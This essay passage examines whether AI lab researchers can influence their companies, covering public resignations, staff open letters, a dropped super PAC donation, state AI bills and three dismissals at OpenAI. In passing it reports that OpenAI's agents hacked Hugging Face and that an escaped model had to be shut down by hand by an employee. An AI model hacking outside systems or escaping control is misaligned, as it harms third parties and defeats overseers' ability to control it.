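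The studies also questioned people only once, so they can't show how growth changes researchers' sense of impact. That would require asking the same people repeatedly, or at least comparing large and small teams doing similar work. Some of Anthropic's staff joined when it had fewer than 100 employees and are presumably still there, but nobody seems to have asked them systematically whether they feel less influential than they used to.

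## Why do researchers leave large labs, and what does leaving achieve?

Researchers who resign from an AI lab sometimes explain their decision in public, which people who stay rarely do. The reasons for many departures are obvious. In July 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), some researchers move because they get offers that are hard to refuse or want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before either company goes public. Amodei has reportedly worried about people joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

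A researcher who changes labs for more money may or may not have felt influential. Researchers who gave other reasons for leaving are more informative, and their reasons vary considerably.

### Research that a large lab won't back

Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after nearly seven years, saying he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". He had led the company's work on reasoning models, one of its most central jobs. The Financial Times reported that he had asked for more staff and compute to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, reportedly thought the company's existing approach was more promising.

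Pachocki may have been right, since a lab that builds one flagship model can't back every senior researcher's favourite idea. But Tworek's case shows that someone can have a large effect on a lab's products and still be unable to work on what he thinks matters most. Tworek later started his own company.

Several well-known researchers have left large labs to start their own. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Part of the attraction is having more chips per person. If 1,000 researchers had equally shared the $4.1 billion of compute Anthropic used for research and training in 2025, each would have had $4.1 million worth. At a new lab that spends $200 million a year on chips and employs 30 researchers, each gets $6.7 million worth and has far fewer colleagues to persuade.

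However, this comparison makes the small lab look better than it is. Its entire yearly budget might not cover one training run at the size of a leading model, so it suits people whose ideas show their value on small models. Someone whose idea shows its value only at large scale, as with the transformer, would be better off waiting for a turn to use Anthropic's computing power.

Small labs also have trouble keeping people. In January 2026, less than a year after Thinking Machines launched, two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence had already lost its chief executive to Meta. Fortune (2026) points out that the largest companies buy so many chips that Nvidia gives them priority, while small labs may struggle to get even the smaller number they need. When Zoph and Metz left, Thinking Machines had released only one product and had said little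 about its business plans. A founder who leaves a large lab to escape commercial pressure may therefore face it again from investors after a year or two.

### More useful on the outside

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years, most recently as an adviser on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. He wrote that he wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry and to publish more freely. He thought he personally could do more elsewhere, but he also called working at OpenAI an extremely high-impact opportunity, so he clearly believed people there could make a difference.

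Brundage's complaint about publishing fits another former employee's description of an "enormous apparatus" of reviewers. Fortune (2024) notes that Brundage was not the first person at OpenAI to have this kind of trouble. Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that was implicitly critical of OpenAI. If a board member gets this reaction, a researcher can guess how the company would receive her own critical draft.

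Brundage later founded AVERI, an independent organisation that aims to audit AI companies' safety work. He explained the idea to New York Magazine, which published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. He said that companies shouldn't mark their own homework, according to a Chinese report on Huxiu that summarised the interviews. This is a good reason to leave even a lab that treats its staff well, because people are unlikely to trust an audit by an employee. However, an outside auditor still needs the company to grant the access that an employee already has.

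At least one of the eight thought research on unemployment and the transition to an AI economy would also go better outside the companies. Pamela Mishkin, who used to lead economic research at OpenAI, complained that people argue about present-day bias or distant extinction but neglect the economic shock in between.

### Running out of chips, and of trust

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had never given the team the compute it promised. Leike also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

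Within two weeks, Leike had joined Anthropic, which would give him the means to continue the same kind of research. He still thought the work could succeed. Fortune (2024) called Anthropic the main beneficiary of such departures. A lab that wants to keep its safety researchers has a fairly easy problem to solve, because they have told it exactly what they need.

Richard Ngo's reasons for leaving OpenAI would have been harder for the company to address, because more chips wouldn't have helped. Ngo, who worked on AI governance there, left in November 2024 and told colleagues that the events of the past year had made it harder for him to trust that his work would benefit the world in the long run. He thought the company was doing well at building AGI, but he had gradually realised how difficult it was to help make the outcome good. He put this down partly to the difficulty of planning for the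 future, and partly to the way enormous stakes make people, including himself, biased and tribal.

Ngo and Leike were part of a larger exodus. Daniel Kokotajlo, another governance researcher who left that year, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16 within months, as people were "individually giving up". He later told New York Magazine that he had tried to change things from inside, but that the leaders were very good at listening and agreeing, and then did nothing. When managers agree but don't act, an employee has little left to try, because there is no objection to answer. OpenAI's managers might remember these conversations differently.

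Many of the eight had come to trust the companies less. They had known about the dangers before they joined, and some had joined because of them. Kokotajlo described the companies as running up a moral debt: they plan to gain power first and use it for good later, but they gain it by building the technology they say is dangerous, and they keep postponing repayment. Jeff Wu, who spent six years at OpenAI before joining and then leaving Anthropic, said the two companies reached the same place by different routes. He said OpenAI emphasised the benefits and played down the worst risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks and told staff that competitors were too irresponsible to be allowed to win.

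Public resignations continued in 2026, including a wave in February (CNN, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a warning that "the world is in peril". He didn't give a specific reason for leaving, but he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, which she feared could lead to the manipulation of users.

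David Robinson, who had worked on OpenAI's safety reports for 12 model releases, quit in the autumn (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, because a well-run plant can survive an ordinary human mistake. He said he and his colleagues were so busy getting from one release to the next that they hardly had time to consider any fundamental change. Robinson had considerable influence by most standards, since he had helped write OpenAI's framework for handling dangerous capabilities, but he couldn't affect the pace of releases, which he thought mattered more.

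### "It's happening anyway"

Jacob Coxon's resignation reached more people than all of these. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had done pretraining research at OpenAI since 2023 before moving to Anthropic in May 2026. On September 8, he announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

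*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the whole thread. Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that some executives used calmer words with the press than in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs to slow down, but less hopeful about preventing a global race. He thought preventing one might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

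He ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or take the moment "to call for different conditions". He was directly attacking the belief in inevitability, and he had worked in the part of the lab where compute matters most.

Coxon told New York Magazine that the job had at first felt like any other mathematical research, and that he could leave the philosophy and strategy to other people. By the end, he was frightened of the model his colleagues were about to train, or if not that one, the next. He decided to leave after discussing Anthropic's plans for the coming year with its head of research. He had assumed that society would take superintelligence seriously as it got close, but some people in those conversations no longer expected regulation to arrive in time. He planned to stop taking part, resign and tell people roughly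 why, and he had no idea what came after that.

His accusations were narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher Anthropic valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He planned to leave the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

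The thread had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Senator Bernie Sanders was among those who took it up (Huamani, 2026, Associated Press). But Coxon was repeating a familiar warning, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

Coxon's resignation drew a new kind of reaction from people who stayed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Only hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a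 vice-president of research at OpenAI, had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

These endorsements probably made the warning much harder to dismiss. Critics can call a departing employee bitter, naive or keen on publicity, but they would find it awkward to say that about the person the company pays to study the problem.

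Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he had disclosed no secret practices and alleged no specific wrongdoing. Another critic thought such general claims would only frighten people and produce terrible policy. Fortune itself complained that Coxon offered the public nothing to do. That is fair, but he had written his appeal for researchers, who did have something they could do.

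*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) offers the best explanation of why Coxon's thread spread. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues that earlier warnings didn't catch on, but that by September the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's mathematical results had made people more receptive. Coxon had also given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting, and Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked safety campaigners to spread the news. Lambert doesn't think anyone expected the thread to spread so far.

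If Lambert is right, Coxon was partly replaceable as a messenger too. Someone else would probably have resigned that autumn, as Robinson did, and might have set off a similar reaction a few weeks later. Lambert also thinks that many frontier-lab employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch, and that human bottlenecks will slow self-improving AI more than they expect. Coxon's resignation may therefore have spread a mistaken forecast as effectively as it would have spread a correct one.

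The resignation drew public attention, but it is hard to say what else it changed, since Amodei gave other reasons for the essay he published days later. Anthropic directly lost one pretraining researcher, who had worked there for four months. By the earlier estimate of how easily a single lab can refill a post, the net loss was equivalent to about a tenth of a researcher.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

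In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that someone who is unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving, which gives them more reason to speak up first.

Economists had mostly relied on exit, meaning customers leaving, to make companies improve, because a company that loses customers loses money. Hirschman had seen this fail in Nigeria, where the state railway remained terrible even though trucks competed with it on long routes. It didn't improve because the government covered the revenue it lost to trucks, and the customers who switched were those who cared most about good service and were most likely to complain.

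OpenAI in 2024 resembles this railway. If nearly half of the employees who worried most about AGI left, the company faced fewer objections and kept raising money as before. But OpenAI employees still spoke up two years later, when some signed the letter calling for a way to slow AI down. Labs keep hiring, and some of the new employees are worried too.

Exit works better when the employer notices the loss and knows why it happened. Leike's departure met both conditions because he was hard to replace, said publicly that he lacked compute, and took his skills to a rival. A junior engineer who quietly leaves to travel meets neither. Exit and voice can also strengthen each other. A manager has more reason to listen to an employee who could easily get another job, and a resignation attracts more attention when colleagues who remain confirm the departing employee's account.

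Timing matters because a person can resign from a job only once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher's objections have a 2% chance each year of changing a company decision, while her public resignation would have a 5% chance. If the company won't decide for five years, staying gives her about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵), and she can still resign near the end. If it will decide next month, staying gives her only about a 0.2% chance, so she would do better to resign now. By the same reasoning, someone like Coxon, who feared the very next models, would leave earlier than a colleague who shares his worries but expects dangerous AI in the 2040s.

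Leaving also has consequences that the person leaving can't control. In probably the most consequential departure in the industry so far, a group of employees left OpenAI in 2020 over its commercial direction and founded Anthropic. Anthropic built a large safety research programme and gave people like Leike somewhere to go, but it also became another well-funded competitor in the race that Coxon resigned over.

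### The case for staying

Hirschman saw that people can leave some organisations without escaping what those organisations produce. Parents who move their child out of a bad public school, for example, still live among its former pupils. Likewise, a researcher who leaves an AI lab is still as exposed to its models as everyone else. Leaving may ease her conscience without making her any safer, and if she was the most careful person on her team, it may make everyone slightly less safe.

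Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, joined a large lab instead of leaving one. He explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design Claude's character at Anthropic, where he started in November 2025. He was convinced that the technology could be catastrophic, and he thought no company had an adequate plan for it. But a few people write the document that describes how Claude should behave, and the model talks to a great many users. Someone who cares about the result can do more good in that job than by criticising the document from outside.

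The blogger Sean Goedecke sets out another, more ambitious argument for staying. An AI powerful enough to end humanity could also save it, so if somebody is going to build one, careful people may be obliged to build it first. The argument only works if one's own lab would do it better than the others, and staff at any lab would like to believe that theirs would.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and quit around August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he wrote that he had lost confidence that "the world was better off because Anthropic existed". He argues that employees who believe their company is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and almost any compromise that does so starts to look justified. He says that Anthropic was once unsure whether to do capabilities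 research at all, later wanted to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think that pushing towards self-improving AI was desirable.

Zarkesh's most original argument is that Anthropic's employees have a motive to assume the worst about competitors. Anthropic's case for racing depends on distrusting other labs, so the better OpenAI behaves, the harder it becomes for them to justify their own work. He cites OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text. Labs normally guard these figures closely. He sees the decision as a sincere offer to cooperate, and worries that his former colleagues will find reasons to refuse it. He concedes that OpenAI may also prefer limits based on this measure for commercial reasons.

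In the letter, he also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for publishing safety research, letting in outside evaluators and delaying its next pretraining run. He judges that it has done more harm than good overall, but doesn't estimate how much later AI would have arrived without it. He thinks this one lab's choices have mattered a great deal, often for the worse.

He also says he didn't recognise how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left and talked to hundreds of people outside. This is a problem for anyone who stays in order to be the cautious voice, because a few more years with the same colleagues may change what they consider cautious. People who leave have motives too, since they would probably like to believe that the very good job they gave up was a bad one.

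Hirschman also argued that as an organisation gets worse, its critics may feel more obliged to stay to prevent something worse still, so leaving gets harder the longer they put it off. He was thinking partly of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, heard them out politely and carried on. Coxon's account of Anthropic is somewhat similar. He told New York Magazine that he could say on a Zoom call that he thought people were about to destroy the world, and as long as everyone was courteous, the call would end and work would continue. He also said that staff call themselves ants and readily move to duller, lower-status jobs when the company needs them. Hirschman hoped that loyalty would make people speak up, but it can also make them very efficient at carrying out a plan they doubt.

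Speaking up from inside a lab can be risky. OpenAI fired three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they say the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but either way, other employees may become more careful about what they say.

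Even so, Hirschman saw some value in officials who were too spineless to resign. Some governments could destroy the world, and he wanted a few doubters still in office when a crisis came. Doubters who stay at labs can be useful for the same reason, since only an employee could have shut down OpenAI's escaped model by hand.

### Who leaves, and who says so

"Not many people leave Anthropic," Zarkesh writes. This roughly matches a 2025 estimate by the venture capital firm SignalFire that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff through their second year, compared with 67% at OpenAI. But at a company of thousands, even a low departure rate means hundreds of people leave, and only a handful of them publish a letter.

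Those few are an unusual group. They can usually afford to go without a salary for a while, and Axios points out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. People leaving OpenAI also used to have to sign a promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign but kept his shares in the end. We can't know how many others signed and said nothing.

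The people who do speak also tend to think that individual actions matter. Leike told OpenAI's staff that he was counting on them to change its culture, Coxon appealed to researchers at every lab, and Zarkesh dedicated his essay to his former colleagues. Brundage and Leike left for places where they expected to have more effect. Coxon and Zarkesh had come to think that their work contributed to something dangerous, and they would have had no need to stop if they had believed it made no difference.

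Resignations are a poor guide to how many researchers feel powerless. Coxon suggested to New York Magazine that staying at a lab can itself be a way of coping with powerlessness, because employees can at least watch the next model being trained, and being close to it feels a little like having control. If he is right, many of the researchers who most doubt their influence still work at the labs.

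## What have researchers changed by acting from inside?

Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026), an Axios article, that a small group of elite researchers has "extraordinary influence" at OpenAI and other leading companies. She thinks some of them now shape the debate over AI safety and regulation nearly as much as Altman or Amodei do. If she is right, the belief that individual researchers are insignificant is badly wrong about at least a few of them.

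It is easy to find out what employees asked for, but much harder to show that they caused what the company did next. The company is often hearing the same complaints from investors, journalists and politicians, and its managers may have been about to change their minds anyway.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff showed the most power in November 2023, when they pressed the board to reinstate Altman as chief executive. The board had dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. A staff letter demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. About 95% of the staff signed it, according to *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, or roughly 730 of some 770 people. The signers threatened to move to Microsoft if the board refused, joining a new AI team that Altman would lead there,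 Fortune (2023) reported. Ilya Sutskever signed too, although he was on the board and had helped remove Altman.

Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, though one, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

The threat worked so well partly because the signers would have given up little by leaving. Quitting in protest usually means losing a job, but these employees could have kept the same boss and most of the same colleagues. They also had powerful allies in the investors, who had billions at stake and still hoped Altman would return if the board resigned, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. Employees had money at stake too, since they were about to get a chance to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Some may have signed because it would have been awkward to refuse when nearly everyone around them had agreed.

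The 730 signers together probably decided who ran the company, even though no ordinary employee's signature made a difference, since 729 would have had the same effect. This gives junior engineers good evidence that many negligible contributions can add up to something.

The letter's effect on AI is less clear. If the board had refused, most of the staff would apparently have done similar work at Microsoft. The more lasting effect may have been to show that OpenAI's board, which was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of investors', couldn't remove a chief executive the staff wanted to keep. That gave anyone relying on the board to stop a dangerous project reason to worry.

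### Thirteen people ask for a right to warn

In June 2024, a much smaller group published an open letter calling for a "right to warn about artificial intelligence". Of the 13 signers, 11 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, according to Robins-Early, in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. Six stayed anonymous. The signers argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. According to The Hill, they wanted companies, among other things, to stop making agreements that banned criticism of AI's risks and to support "a culture of open criticism".

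OpenAI had already started to give way on the first of these. In May, after journalists exposed the promise that departing staff had to sign to keep their shares, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't enforce the promise. The press, and people like Kokotajlo who had refused to sign, deserve more credit for that than the letter. In 2025, California passed SB 53, a law that protects some whistleblowers at AI companies. The letter may have helped bring the issue to politicians' attention, but many other people helped too.

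These signers had less leverage than the staff of 2023. Former employees can't threaten to quit, so they had to rely on their knowledge and credibility. Their request would also have taken some control away from executives, whereas the 2023 letter got the chief executive his job back.

### Refusing a customer together

In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter headed "We Will Not Be Divided", in which nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI.

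The signers were trying to solve a version of the problem that makes people believe AI's course is inevitable. A customer with several possible suppliers needs only one to agree. If three labs each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all three refused would be only 51% (0.8³). A lab that expects its rivals to give in also has less reason to hold out. Staff at several companies can make a joint refusal more likely by showing each company that the others' employees object too.

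There is little sign that the letter worked. When TechRadar wrote about it, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Curi reports, however, that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Staff may therefore have done more to make it hard for Anthropic to compromise than to stop other companies from taking its place.

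### Why scarce skills give staff power

In an early-2025 essay for Brookings, the venture capitalist Roy Bahat attributes this power to how hard AI researchers are to replace. At most technology companies, he writes, thousands of people could do nearly any job. But few people can make a frontier model more capable, and training more takes years because the work often calls for doctoral-level knowledge. Losing staff can be fatal to an AI lab, so its managers have to take their views seriously. Bahat says executives at the labs agree with this in private.

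A simple calculation shows how this leverage works, and who has most of it. Suppose *k* employees object to a policy, each would really leave with probability *q*, and each departure would cost the company *L*. The company expects to lose *k* × *q* × *L* if it ignores them. If changing the policy would cost *V*, it has a financial reason to give way when

*k* × *q* × *L* > *V*

Suppose *V* is $30 million and 1,000 ordinary employees object. If each would cost $1 million to replace and has a 2% chance of leaving, the company's expected loss is $20 million, which is less than *V*, so it can ignore them. If a star employee objects, and has a 20% chance of leaving at a cost of $200 million, the expected loss is $40 million, which is more than *V*. These numbers are invented, but pay offers in the hundreds of millions suggest that a few people are in the star's position. An OpenAI investor told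 Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep the best researchers.

The probability that researchers will leave, *q*, matters as much as the cost of their leaving. In 2023, Microsoft's job offers made *q* close to 1 for most of OpenAI's staff. It is probably much lower for someone who wants the whole industry to slow down, since the obvious alternative is to join a competitor that is also racing.

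Growth in compute can strengthen the staff's position in this bargain, because the more chips a lab has per researcher, the more output it loses when a good researcher leaves. But executives decide who gets the chips, so a researcher can refuse to work on a project but can't move its chips to another one. Bahat accepts that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a risky model, because training costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more and the company's leaders control the budget.

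Bahat expects that when people resign because they can't change a lab's direction, their replacements will often have similar ideas. This makes a resignation less of a loss to the cause. It also gives the staff as a whole more power, because a company can't replace a worried researcher with a calmer one if most of the people who can do the job are worried.

Some of Bahat's other assumptions look weaker now. He says employees have less incentive than their bosses to maximise the value of the company's stock whatever the consequences. That may be true, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public, and many of their staff stand to make a great deal of money. Bahat also admits employees have hardly begun to organise. He suggests they could seek a representative on the board, or set up a body like the works councils that advise managers in some countries. Such arrangements would help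 the ordinary 1,000 most, because a star can already get a meeting with the chief executive.

### A petition the bosses signed

On July 28, 2026, a week after news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which some people in the industry credited with the summer's training pauses. The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

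The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, without specifying when anyone should use it. This probably helped the statement get so many signatures. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reported an early count of 1,134, and Willison later gave a total of 1,324.

Support varied between companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a count of signatures from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. By this count, 546 people at Anthropic had signed (9.8% of staff), compared with 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). The last two percentages are probably too low. LinkedIn listed 10,473 people at OpenAI, but the company had planned to reach only about 8,000 by the end of the year. That would put its share at 4.4% or more. A large majority at each company still hadn't signed by then, although some may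 not have heard about the letter in time.

The petition was unusual for a staff rebellion because company leaders signed it too, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported it. We can't tell how much Amodei was following his employees when he signed. The signers also addressed the government, so their employers didn't have to concede anything.

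Not every boss was in favour. Mark Zuckerberg published an argument against centralised control of AI on the same day, even though his own chief scientist had signed. Huxiu also mentions critics who suspected that leading companies wanted regulation that would benefit them. This is a fair worry about any company that asks for regulation, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of ordinary researchers would sign.

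John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave probably the best reason for signing when he wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. The two labs in the earlier example would each slow down if they expected the other to, but they lack this common knowledge. A leader who sees a rival's chief scientist on the list has some reason to think the rival would cooperate. By September, Amodei was calling for a slower pace in an essay whose title repeated the petition's main phrase, and Altman had agreed with him. They may have reached this view independently of the petition, since both had also seen what their models did that summer.

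The government hasn't done what the signers asked. In late September, six technology executives, including Brockman, signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. The executives promised to work with independent auditors and to keep AI tools from breaking into systems in unintended ways, according to cnyes' *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. Those promises are useful, but they don't create a tool for slowing down every frontier lab.

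### The $25 million that never arrived

The clearest sign of staff influence concerns a political donation. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can spend unlimited money on elections. It backs candidates who favour the AI industry and opposes many who want stricter rules. It had said that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They paid the first half, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did not pay the second.

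OpenAI employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about the super PAC, an employee told Transformer for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, the company stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of the statement, according to internal messages that Lovely reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026). Ten days later, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here".

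Brockman's own explanation therefore supports the view that his employees influenced him. But Leading the Future had expected the money in the first quarter, so the payment was already at least a month late when employees confronted Lehane in May. Brockman may already have had doubts for his own reasons, or he may have been responding to earlier complaints. He had also faced heavy criticism from outside the company. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, attributes the decision to "intense backlash", and Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, thought pressure from inside and outside the company had caused it.

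*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees had given Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000 of their own money by July. The donation Brockman dropped was about 116 times as large. If complaints from staff had even a 1% chance of being the deciding factor, their expected value was greater than everything the seven had donated.

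Leading the Future still had plenty of money. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given $50 million, and the group kept the Brockmans' first $25 million. In October, it was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, cnyes reports. Brockman had said only that he had no plans to donate "at this time".

Employees may have won less from the June statement than they thought. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed it, and his colleague Shantanu Jain pointed out that staff could now show it to people in Congress. But Transformer found that the statement left out Lehane's role in advising on the super PAC's creation. The head of an affiliated group had also described OpenAI as one of its funders a month earlier. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money.

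### Laws in Illinois and California

Researchers and other staff at OpenAI also told Curi that they had helped push the company from resisting state regulation to working with legislators.

Researchers' best example of influence from inside is in Illinois, where OpenAI had supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees told the company they were disappointed, it dropped its support within weeks and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger safety bill, according to Transformer. This happened before the Hugging Face attack in July and the release of OpenAI's Astra in September, so neither can explain the change. Staff pressure is a plausible cause, although politicians and campaigners were also pressing the company.

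OpenAI announced on September 9 that it supported four California bills. They include SB 813, which sets out how the state will approve independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that the company had previously declined to endorse some of these bills and changed its mind because of the recent jump in what AI could do. A spokesperson similarly told Curi that OpenAI has a lot of internal debate, but that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drives its policy.

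The company's account and the employees' account can both be true. Researchers run the tests that show executives what a new model can do, and Lehane cites an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist among his reasons. A researcher who measures a dangerous ability and explains it clearly to her bosses may change the company's policy without threatening to resign. Because this influence depends more on evidence than on how scarce her skills are, an employee who would be easy to replace can have it too.

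People close to the companies gave Curi a less flattering explanation. They said executives were adapting to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents, and tried to shape the rules instead of simply opposing them because they had come to see some regulation as inevitable. This fits with OpenAI hiring three specialists in state policy as efforts to regulate AI intensified, which Axios reports in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). In California, the incidents also worried Governor Gavin Newsom, who ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

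OpenAI's support probably made little difference to the two auditing laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the legislature had already passed both bills when the company endorsed them, and that Newsom signed them the same day. He would have signed them anyway, unless he was waiting to hear from OpenAI. Staff may therefore have influenced OpenAI's position with almost no effect on the law.

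### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the day after news of Brockman's donation became public, OpenAI announced that it had fired Wang, Korbak and Balesni. The company said they had gone outside its procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The case involved their work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

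The three see the dismissals as punishment, but OpenAI's explanation could be correct, since people who care strongly about safety have more reason than most to share a worrying result with an evaluator. A lab also has to protect some secrets, including weaknesses that attackers could exploit. But the company decides which information is sensitive, which gives it a lot of power over what its employees can tell others.

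The dismissals show that scarce skills don't protect everyone. Safety researchers may be less protected than colleagues who improve the flagship model, because *L* measures the employer's loss from a departure and excludes the harm to the public.

Executives also have to consider how the government sees them. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called it an incredible partner. If the source's view spreads, executives will have a reason to listen to their researchers less.

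### Does changing a company change how AI turns out?

Employees have probably changed some of their companies' decisions, but most of their successes concern statements, donations and endorsements. These affect AI only if they influence an election or a law that then changes what labs do. Even a law can take years to have an effect. California's register of auditors doesn't have to exist until January 2029, by which time AI companies will have trained many more models.

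Laws have a great advantage over changes inside a single lab because they can also apply to less careful rivals. This addresses the objection of the senior researcher who thinks his company's restraint would be pointless. It also makes OpenAI's change of position in Illinois potentially more important than a similar promise about its own models. Its importance depends on whether the bill would have passed anyway, which nobody has shown either way.

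Researchers' influence also doesn't always make things go better. The employees who brought back Altman had more effect on OpenAI than the 13 who asked for a right to warn, but people who worry about the company's direction may wish it had been the other way round. Researchers can be wrong about policy too, since knowing a lot about how models behave doesn't make them experts on elections or the law.

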